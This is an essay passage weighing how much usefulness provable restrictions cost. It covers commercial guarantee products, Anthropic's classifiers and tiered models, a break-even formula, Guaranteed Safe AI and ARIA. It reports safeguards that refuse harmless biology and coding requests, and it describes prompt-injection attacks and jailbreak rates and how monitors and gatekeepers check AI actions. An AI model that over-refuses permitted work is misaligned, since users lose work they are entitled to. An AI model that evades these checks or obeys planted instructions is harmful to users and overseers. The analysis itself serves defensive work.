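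AgentDojo gives a rough idea of the size of this fixed loss. By Costa and colleagues' count, a perfect planner could complete about 79% of the benchmark's tasks without help. GPT-5.5 scored 86.6% on the multi-agent version without protection and 66.0% under the joint protocol. Better planning could therefore recover about 13 of the 20.6 points lost, perhaps slightly more because a program with enough branches can handle some of the remaining tasks. Recovering the other 7 would require the user's help or a weaker guarantee. This gap would grow as unprotected agents improve, reaching about 21 points for an agent that solved every task.

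## Guarantees in commercial products

Several companies now sell guarantees on what an AI system may output or do. When such a product stays on sale, its maker and at least some customers accept the loss of usefulness. But companies rarely announce the guarantees they tried and dropped, so the products on sale probably make this loss look smaller than it usually is. Vendors also seldom publish figures for lost usefulness.

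| Product | What it guarantees | Basis | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured outputs (Anthropic and others) | An answer fits a given format | Mask on the model's tokens | No, developers request it in each call |
| Automated Reasoning checks (Amazon) | A logical translation of the answer agrees with a set of rules | Proof, after a language model has translated the text | No |
| Policy in AgentCore (Amazon) | No tool call breaks the customer's rules | Check before each call, plus proofs about the rules | No |
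| FIDES in Agent Framework (Microsoft) | Untrusted data can't trigger actions reserved for trusted data | Labels on data and a check before each call | No, developers add it |
| Lockdown Mode (OpenAI) | ChatGPT can't use certain functions | Switch | No |
| Next-word prediction in Gboard (Google) | One person's typing has little effect on the model | Proof | Yes |

Only some of the guarantees in commercial products are proofs. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, a theorem bounds how much training can learn from any one user. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode deterministically disables some functions regardless of what the model does, but OpenAI offers no proof that the remaining functions are safe. Some claims are advertising, such as Amazon's promise of a proof that an answer is accurate.

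### Guaranteed formats

Structured outputs are probably the easiest guarantee to buy. The developer sends a schema describing the required fields and their types, and constrained decoding makes the answer match it. Anthropic offers structured outputs on all its models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Amazon also offers them on open-weight models.

Anthropic advertises its structured outputs feature as producing JSON that is "always valid", but the feature's manual, *Structured outputs*, lists three exceptions. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. An answer that reaches its length limit may be incomplete. If the schema allows only certain phrases, Claude may return one with different capitalisation, such as "Conversation Topic 3" instead of "Conversation topic 3", and no error message warns the developer.

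The guarantee also covers less than a developer might want. A schema can require a whole number but not a number of at least 100. Anthropic's software removes such a limit from the schema and mentions it in the field's description instead. Claude's answer can therefore break the limit, though some versions of the software check for this afterwards. Schemas also can't describe structures that contain themselves, such as a comment thread with replies to replies. One request can include at most 20 tools with guaranteed inputs and at most 24 optional fields.

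Developers lose two functions in this mode. Claude can't attach citations to a JSON answer, and the developer can't write the opening words of the answer for Claude to continue. The other drawbacks are small. The first request with a new schema takes longer while the software compiles the schema, and each request uses slightly more input tokens because Anthropic adds an explanation of the format.

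In *Claude Developer Platform의 구조화된 출력*, the Korean version of its launch announcement, Anthropic promises all this with no effect on the model's performance. Lee and colleagues' tests support the claim for at least one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which did slightly better with masked JSON than in free text. But a careless schema could still reduce accuracy. Claude fills in required fields before optional ones, so if "answer" is required and "reason" is optional, it has to answer before it reasons, the order that worsened GPT-3.5 Turbo's results in Tam and colleagues' experiments. A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic tells developers to leave the reasoning in Claude's separate thinking text, which is much like the free reasoning that preserved accuracy in CRANE.

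### Amazon's proofs about answers

Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. The company uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and a language model turns it into logical rules and variables. Suppose the policy grants parental leave after one year of service, and a chatbot tells an employee with eight months' service that they qualify. A language model translates the exchange into something like "service = 8 months, eligible = yes". A logic solver then proves that this contradicts the rules.

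AWS first advertised Automated Reasoning checks in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) as giving "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. At the general release, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees". The manual, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, describes a narrower guarantee, in which a result of "valid" covers only the parts of the text that the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The check may pass this statement if no variable records whether the note is genuine.

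The proof also starts only after the translation. If the language model mistranslates eight months as eight years, the solver's proof will be valid but about the wrong claim. A valid proof has no error rate, so the "up to 99% accuracy" advertised in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) presumably describes the whole process, including the translation. The figure is also a best case, so customers can't infer much from it about how accurate the checks would be on their own rules.

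The checks work only in US English. They also need a complete response, so an application can't show checked text as the model writes it. They add a delay that grows with the number of variables, and AWS charges for every check. Rules with exponents or irrational numbers may be too complex for the solver.

The product reports what it finds but doesn't block answers. The customer's own software decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question, so the loss of coverage depends on the customer's policy. A customer who withholds only answers that contradict the rules may lose few good ones. Requiring a result of "valid" also excludes every good answer that the product can't translate clearly. The manual gives no figure for either policy.

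### Enforced rules for agents

Amazon's other product, Policy in AgentCore, does block actions. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It checks an agent's tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Once the customer attaches a set of rules to the gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule allows. The guarantee described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* covers only calls that go through the gateway.

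AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an online shop with a rule that allows a bulk discount if the customer has platinum status, orders at least 50 items and isn't buying limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's status comes from their login, so the model can't invent it. The model supplies the quantity and the product types, and the gateway rejects the call if either breaks the rule.

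AWS uses mathematical proof to check the rules themselves, which it writes in a simple language called Cedar. Suppose one rule lets gold customers have refunds under $100, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Prohibitions override permissions in Cedar, so gold customers would get no refunds at all. The software detects the conflict and doesn't attach the rules until someone fixes them. It can also prove whether an edited rule allows more requests than the old one. These proofs can reduce the loss of usefulness by catching rules that mistakenly block legitimate work.

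These guarantees don't show that the rules are adequate. The rules check who is making a request and what values it contains, but nothing in AWS's examples records whether a value came from an untrusted file. If an injection led the agent to request a permitted refund, the rules would allow it. Cedar also keeps no record of earlier requests, so a $500 limit on refunds wouldn't by itself stop an agent from making several $400 refunds.

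Information-flow rules fill the first of these gaps. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft announced in May that FIDES, the information-flow system by Costa and colleagues, had become part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and whether it is private. Microsoft argues that developers should assume an attacker can make an agent do anything its user could ask it to do, so security can't rely only on safeguards that usually work.

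The best evidence of how much usefulness FIDES loses still comes from the research version, which scored about 30 points below an ordinary agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The loss would probably be smaller with a newer model that plans better, as it was for Kolluri and colleagues' PRUDENTIA. Microsoft considers the system good enough to offer, but its release isn't evidence that many customers use it. Microsoft said in its announcement that most agents in production still rely on a defensive prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions.

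### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes a cruder approach and removes the functions an attacker could use to steal data. Without it, an attacker might plant instructions on a web page telling ChatGPT to open the attacker's web address with the user's private details written into it. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can open only stored copies of pages, so its browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network.

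OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) launched the setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. It is off unless a user or administrator turns it on, and the list of lost functions is long:

- Search results may be out of date, incomplete or missing, because ChatGPT can't reach the live web.
- Deep research, which searches many sources and writes a report, doesn't work at all, and neither does agent mode.
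- ChatGPT can't download files or fetch pictures from the web, and code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network.
- On personal accounts, ChatGPT loses live access to outside services, along with its finance and shopping features.

Lockdown Mode turns off ChatGPT's agent mode but still lets users upload files and generate pictures. OpenAI gives no figure for the overall loss of usefulness, but it is close to total for anyone who mainly uses ChatGPT as an agent. FIDES would let an agent keep working as long as it didn't act on untrusted data, whereas Lockdown Mode disables the agent even for tasks that involve no untrusted data. In return, users don't have to answer approval requests or write policies.

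As the launch post says, Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" tools. But OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, states that the setting "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", because risks remain in connected apps, unexpected combinations of functions and new techniques. Administrators decide which apps stay on in workplaces with managed accounts. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A prompt injection in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

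OpenAI recommends the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most users. The company evidently thinks these losses are worth accepting only when the data are unusually sensitive. Personal users can also turn the mode off for a single chat.

### Private training in a phone keyboard

Of the products covered here, only Gboard gives ordinary users a mathematical guarantee by default. Google reported in 2023 that all of Gboard's next-word prediction neural networks had differential-privacy guarantees, and that it would require them for future ones. These guarantees limit the influence of everything a person's device contributes to training. This is stronger protection than VaultGemma's, which limits only the influence of each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

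The loss is easier to accept in a keyboard than in a chatbot. The models only have to suggest a word, and users can ignore a bad one. A popular keyboard also has a huge number of users, and McKenna and colleagues estimate that strong privacy reduces performance much less when the data come from more people. So Gboard is good evidence that private training can be practical at scale, but weak evidence about what customers would accept in a general-purpose model.

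### What developers pay for safeguards without proof

None of these products provides a proof about a frontier model's general behaviour, such as a proof that no prompt can make it help with a weapon. Anthropic writes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, which would mean that nobody sells a frontier model certified against every jailbreak. Developers use tested safeguards instead, and the usefulness they give up for these is a good comparison for the loss from provable restrictions.

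Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that watch conversations and block harmful ones. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on written rules about what Claude may discuss. It has published the costs of two versions:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless queries | 0.38 points more | 0.05% |
| Result of attack tests | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

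In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers write that the first version's compute and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Developers rarely say publicly that such a loss was too large. Compute was probably the bigger problem, because refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points, or about one more refusal in every 260 queries. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this increase wasn't statistically significant.

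The second version uses less compute because it examines most conversations only briefly. Its main classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's answers together, which cut successful attacks by more than half but would have added 50% to compute if it had read everything. A detector that needs much less compute therefore screens all traffic first, using calculations Claude has already made while answering, and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. A certified system can't easily save compute this way, because its guarantee would fail if an attacker got past the first detector. That detector would need its own certificate, like the router in Sun and colleagues' image classifier.

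The two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Anthropic measured the 0.05% over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic but calculated the 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, which treats the first version's increase over an unguarded model as a total refusal rate. Compute fell so much that these details hardly matter.

### One model sold with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic has accepted much larger losses for its strongest models. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers handed queries to a weaker model in less than 5% of sessions on average. They blocked nearly all questions about biology, including harmless ones, and Anthropic called the safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that developing more precise safeguards first would have delayed the release by weeks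 or months. In Leike's terms, the company avoided a time-to-deployment tax by accepting a larger performance tax for some users.

The loss of usefulness then mostly shrank. It first grew for programmers, because when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension, it added a new classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. In August, an update cut the number of biology queries passed to a weaker model by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that reduction came from loosening the restriction to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. A developer can change a tested safeguard in this way within weeks, without having to redo a proof.

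Anthropic still sells one underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November that anyone could use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

The published differences between the two forms are small. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. That gap is well within the margin of error, since Anthropic put the standard error for earlier models on this benchmark at about 4 points. The Fable scores can also include work by the weaker models that take over flagged tasks.

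However, Anthropic's choice of benchmarks hides the largest losses. For two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, the company reports only Mythos's score among the 5.2 models. In earlier tests with the fallback to a weaker model switched off, the safeguards kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, which suggests what the missing scores might look like. Most users therefore lose almost no usefulness to these safeguards, but a few lose nearly all of it.

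Sales of Fable can't show how much customers would pay to avoid the safeguards, because Fable and Mythos both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and most customers aren't eligible for Mythos. The application programmes are more informative, because Anthropic set them up for security teams and life scientists whose legitimate work the safeguards obstruct. It decided that checking who these customers are was better than making them accept a less useful model.

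## Whether the cost rules out frontier deployment

Each step of the commercial argument against provably restricting the most capable models holds only in some markets. The argument is that buyers pay for capability and a restricted model is less capable, so a company that sells guarantees would lose customers to rivals that don't. It would then drop the guarantees or never offer them. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour guarantees, accept that developers have a reason to skip expensive safety measures.

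### How competition affects guarantees

Most buyers pay for capability, and vendors leave nearly all the guarantees now on sale switched off by default. But a seller loses few customers by offering an optional guarantee, because anyone who dislikes it can leave it off. Competition is a bigger threat to guarantees that protect people other than the buyer, such as a proof that a model can't help design a weapon, because few buyers would switch them on.

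How far a restricted model lags depends on whether the guarantee is built into its weights or enforced by software around it. Guarantees in the weights put VaultGemma about six years behind ordinary models and LipNeXt about 13, and a general-purpose product could hardly compete that far behind. Software can protect the newest model on the day of its release, but it may cancel out much of that model's improvement over older ones. On both benchmarks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, GPT-5.5 under the joint protocol solved fewer tasks than the older GPT-4.1 did without protection.

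Rivals that don't restrict their models win only if buyers are willing to use an unrestricted system. Ammann, who directs a British research programme, argues in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that organisations forgo useful AI because they can't trust it, for example in balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains. In such fields the baseline is the existing process, not an unrestricted model. A restricted controller that captures, say, 60% of the possible savings is more useful than an unrestricted one that operators won't use.

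A seller can also make an expensive safeguard cheaper instead of dropping it, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, although a safeguard that must be proven to work allows fewer shortcuts.

### When a restriction pays for itself

For a buyer who bears the cost of failures, a restriction pays when

A provable restriction is worth its cost in frontier deployment if (share of tasks lost × value of a task) + added running cost < (fall in the rate of serious failures × cost of one failure).

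Suppose a provable restriction lowers an agent's task completion rate by 5.4 percentage points, each completed task is worth $10, and the extra compute costs 10 cents per task. The restriction then costs 0.054 × $10 + $0.10 = $0.64 per task. If it prevents one serious failure in every 10,000 tasks, it saves money when a failure costs more than $0.64 × 10,000 = $6,400.

The table applies the same calculation to three kinds of system. The figures are invented, except for the payments agent's task losses. Garby and colleagues measured the 29-point loss when they switched on CaMeL's policies for GPT-5.2 in banking. Kolluri and colleagues measured the 7-point loss for PRUDENTIA when no user was available to approve actions. For the grid controller, a year of operation counts as one task.

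| System | Value of a task | Points lost | Added running cost | Total cost per task | Serious failures prevented | Pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5 cents | 5 | 0.1 cents | 0.35 cents | 1 in 1 million answers | $3,500 |
| Payments agent, CaMeL's loss | $2 | 29 | 6 cents | 64 cents | 1 in 5,000 tasks | $3,200 |
| Payments agent, PRUDENTIA's loss | $2 | 7 | 6 cents | 20 cents | 1 in 5,000 tasks | $1,000 |
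| Power grid controller | $200 million | 10 | $1 million | $21 million | 1 in 100 years | $2.1 billion |

Few chatbot mistakes cost anyone $3,500, so this guarantee would make sense for medical or legal advice but not for casual questions. A format guarantee costs far less. If a mask adds a hundredth of a cent per answer and prevents one broken output per 100 answers, it saves money if a broken output costs more than a cent. That probably explains why format guarantees are so widely available.

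For the payments agent, the answer depends heavily on how often attacks would succeed without the guarantee. Many business invoices exceed both the $1,000 and $3,200 thresholds. But the strongest models already resist most injections, and the calculation should count only failures that cheaper safeguards would have missed. If the guarantee prevents one theft in 100,000 tasks rather than one in 5,000, the thresholds rise to $20,000 and $64,000.

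A blackout across a large region could well cost more than $2.1 billion. But it is hard to know that the restriction prevents one such blackout per century, because nobody can test a controller for long enough to measure a rate that low. A proof can replace that measurement only if its model of the grid is right.

The condition leaves out the cost of developing the guarantee. The cost per task depends on how many tasks share it: $1 million spread over 10 million tasks adds 10 cents to each. The condition also counts a lost task as worth nothing, but a person can often do the task instead, in which case the loss is only what the agent would have saved.

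### The case for guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that systems built under their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, could remain competitive with unrestricted ones. One reason is that developers have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new model, whereas a safety specification and a verification method may serve many models, so each new one takes less work to check. Such reuse is most plausible when the guarantee is in software around the model.

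They also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports engineering theory more than proof, because bridge designers rely on estimates and safety margins.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's defence of the proposal, describes a design that could keep the loss of usefulness small. It pairs an advanced AI controller with a simple, cautious one. On a power grid, it might work like this:

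1. The AI controller proposes an action, such as sending more power through a particular line.
2. A verifier works out every state the grid could reach over the next few moments, according to its world model.
3. If the cautious controller could bring the grid back to safety from all of those states, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the cautious controller takes over.

The verifier only has to prove that the AI's next step is recoverable, not that its whole strategy is safe. The restriction reduces usefulness only when the verifier rejects an action that would have been fine.

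The number of needless rejections depends on how precise the world model is. Ammann argues that a model can be accurate without being exact, for instance by giving only an upper bound of 50 degrees for a temperature. This makes modelling easier but reduces usefulness further. Suppose a power line must stay below 90 degrees and an action would heat it to 70. If the model's upper bound for the line is 95, the verifier has to reject the action.

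In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that AI train neural networks to discover useful algorithms, then convert what the networks have learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. Secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof. They write that "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit", because neural networks' strength is learning, and ordinary code can run a known algorithm just as efficiently.

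There is little evidence on whether the loss of usefulness rules out frontier deployment. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes extracting Python code from a trained network and proving that it adds numbers correctly, which he calls a toy example. Zac Hatfield-Dodds replies in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so banning general AI in favour of verified software would be "uncompetitive". Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger case for now, because nobody has come close to converting a frontier language model into verified code.

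Tegmark and Omohundro don't depend entirely on the loss of usefulness being zero. They note that the world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023 and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Preventing a large enough disaster justifies almost any loss of usefulness, provided the guarantee makes the disaster less likely. They argue that if no proof exists that a finite computer has a safety property, there must be some way for the computer to violate that property. But a proof may exist that nobody has found, and the argument covers only the computer, not the world around it.

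### Whether anyone can write the specification

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that guarantees against the most serious threats are out of reach in the near term, however much developers would give up for them, because nobody can model those threats well enough. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults in the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but not a defective transistor or a bad landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Even perfect verification of the software would therefore leave about 80% of the risk, so the break-even condition should count only the risk removed as a benefit.

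Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds adds that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

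Even in software, some harms are hard to specify. In a comment on Dickson's essay, one reader imagines a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Although it is feasible to prove that a program behaves as intended, proving that it harms no other system would require a description of all other systems and their undiscovered bugs.

Supporters reply that useful guarantees can be narrower. Another commenter on the essay notes that Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating bodies. Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved, rather than try to verify existing ones. Certified image classifiers follow that approach, but it can reduce accuracy, and most of AD-CERT's loss of accuracy came from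 making the network easy to verify.

These replies work where people can describe the danger in terms that software can check, such as a line's temperature, a login or the payee of a transfer. They don't help with a harm like psychological manipulation. A commenter on Ammann's defence asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology and, if the answer is to limit such AIs to tasks that people can verify, what fraction of economically valuable work that covers. No good estimate seems to exist. Dickson's obstacle therefore limits which tasks the system can do, because a system that may act only with a proof is useless for any task whose dangers nobody can specify.

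### The falling cost of proof

AI agents made machine-checked proof much cheaper in 2026, which weakens the objection that verification takes too much expert labour. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) notes that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is roughly five working hours per line.

By contrast, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote a correctness proof for part of a compiler under human guidance. The researchers wrote none of the formal proof. In September, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reported the verification of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The two researchers gave Claude 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words, and the agents worked for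 2,153 hours. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the rented computers cost extra.

That figure understates the full cost because the subscriptions charge a flat rate and because it excludes the researchers' time. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2, the agents' 235 million output tokens alone would have cost about $9,400. The agents also processed 174 billion input tokens, nearly all from a cache.

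Costs per proof vary widely. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports average costs of $0.36 and $1.03 on two benchmarks for each verification condition, one of the statements that together establish a program's correctness. Preparation added up to $0.17. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. It bases this on another agent's average of $12.60 per problem. At $1.20 per goal, the sum of $1.03 and $0.17, the range would be $84,000 to $168,000. Neither estimate is reliable, because goals differ greatly in difficulty and agents fail on some of them.

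Costs may well fall further. In October, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reported a system that cost up to 30.9% less than its strongest competitor and had the best success rate on all five benchmarks. Even a $1.8 million proof adds less than 2 cents per task when its cost is spread over 100 million tasks. For software with many users, the cost of finding the proof is therefore no longer a strong reason to reject a guarantee.

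This doesn't answer Dickson, who had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs and thought the difficulty was in modelling and specification. Agents can now write some specifications too. In *SpecAgent* (2026), this cost about $0.62 per program, whereas specifying and verifying one parser by hand took five months. But specifications derived from existing code mostly describe what the code does, and people still have to decide what it should do. Ammann agrees that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

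### ARIA's change of direction

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal in practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple led the programme before Ammann took over. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks each output before it takes effect.

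ARIA has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the plan into tools for modelling and proof.

In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems such as grids and supply chains, though existing projects continued. It said that progress in AI had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann wrote in May that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

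In both decisions, companies released powerful models without waiting for guarantees, which supports the competition argument in one respect. But neither decision shows that a guaranteed controller loses too much usefulness.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. One precedent is HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. It produced verified flight software that expert attackers couldn't break, including software for a crewed helicopter. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

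Results on usefulness are still scarce. In the work on physical systems, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't test whether a system with guarantees can compete with an ordinary one.

### Liability, insurance and common rules

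The break-even condition applies only if whoever pays for the guarantee also bears the full cost of failures, and often they don't. In the $6,400 example, a company that bears only a tenth of the harm its agent causes breaks even on the guarantee only when a failure costs $64,000. Making the company liable for all the harm would bring the threshold back to $6,400 without requiring any particular technology.

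Liability works less well for disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs the grid controller in the table, and a blackout would cost $5 billion. For society, the guarantee is worth its price, since $5 billion exceeds the threshold of $2.1 billion. But the firm can lose at most $1 billion, which is below the threshold, so it has no financial reason to buy the guarantee.

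Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, because the insurer would have to cover losses beyond the firm's own assets and would charge for the risk. It could also give firms a reason to use guarantees against smaller losses. If an agent causes a $10,000 failure once in every 10,000 tasks, insuring it costs at least $1 per task, so a guarantee that reliably prevented those failures for 64 cents per task would pay for itself through lower premiums.

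Insurers would still need a reason to trust the proof. They can estimate the rate of common failures from past claims, but for a rare disaster they would have to judge the world model. Dickson also points out that a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the system that answers is the one in the proof, and expects guarantees about physical systems to need continuous inspections. Ammann's list of unsolved problems includes confirming which system is running and proving a system's safety to outsiders without revealing confidential information.

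A rule that binds every seller removes the competitive disadvantage, because no lawful rival can offer buyers a more useful model by leaving it unrestricted. Buyers would still lose some usefulness. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal for such a rule to drug approval. Developers would have to prove that a potentially harmful AI meets agreed standards, and all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to block code without such a proof. In his talk, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

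The rule would have to cover nearly every country and hardware maker, or buyers could go elsewhere. It would also have to name properties that developers can prove, or it would amount to a ban.

Procurement rules need much less agreement. A grid operator could require every bidder to prove that its controller keeps each line below a stated temperature. All bidders would then face the same restriction and could compete on how little usefulness their controllers lose.
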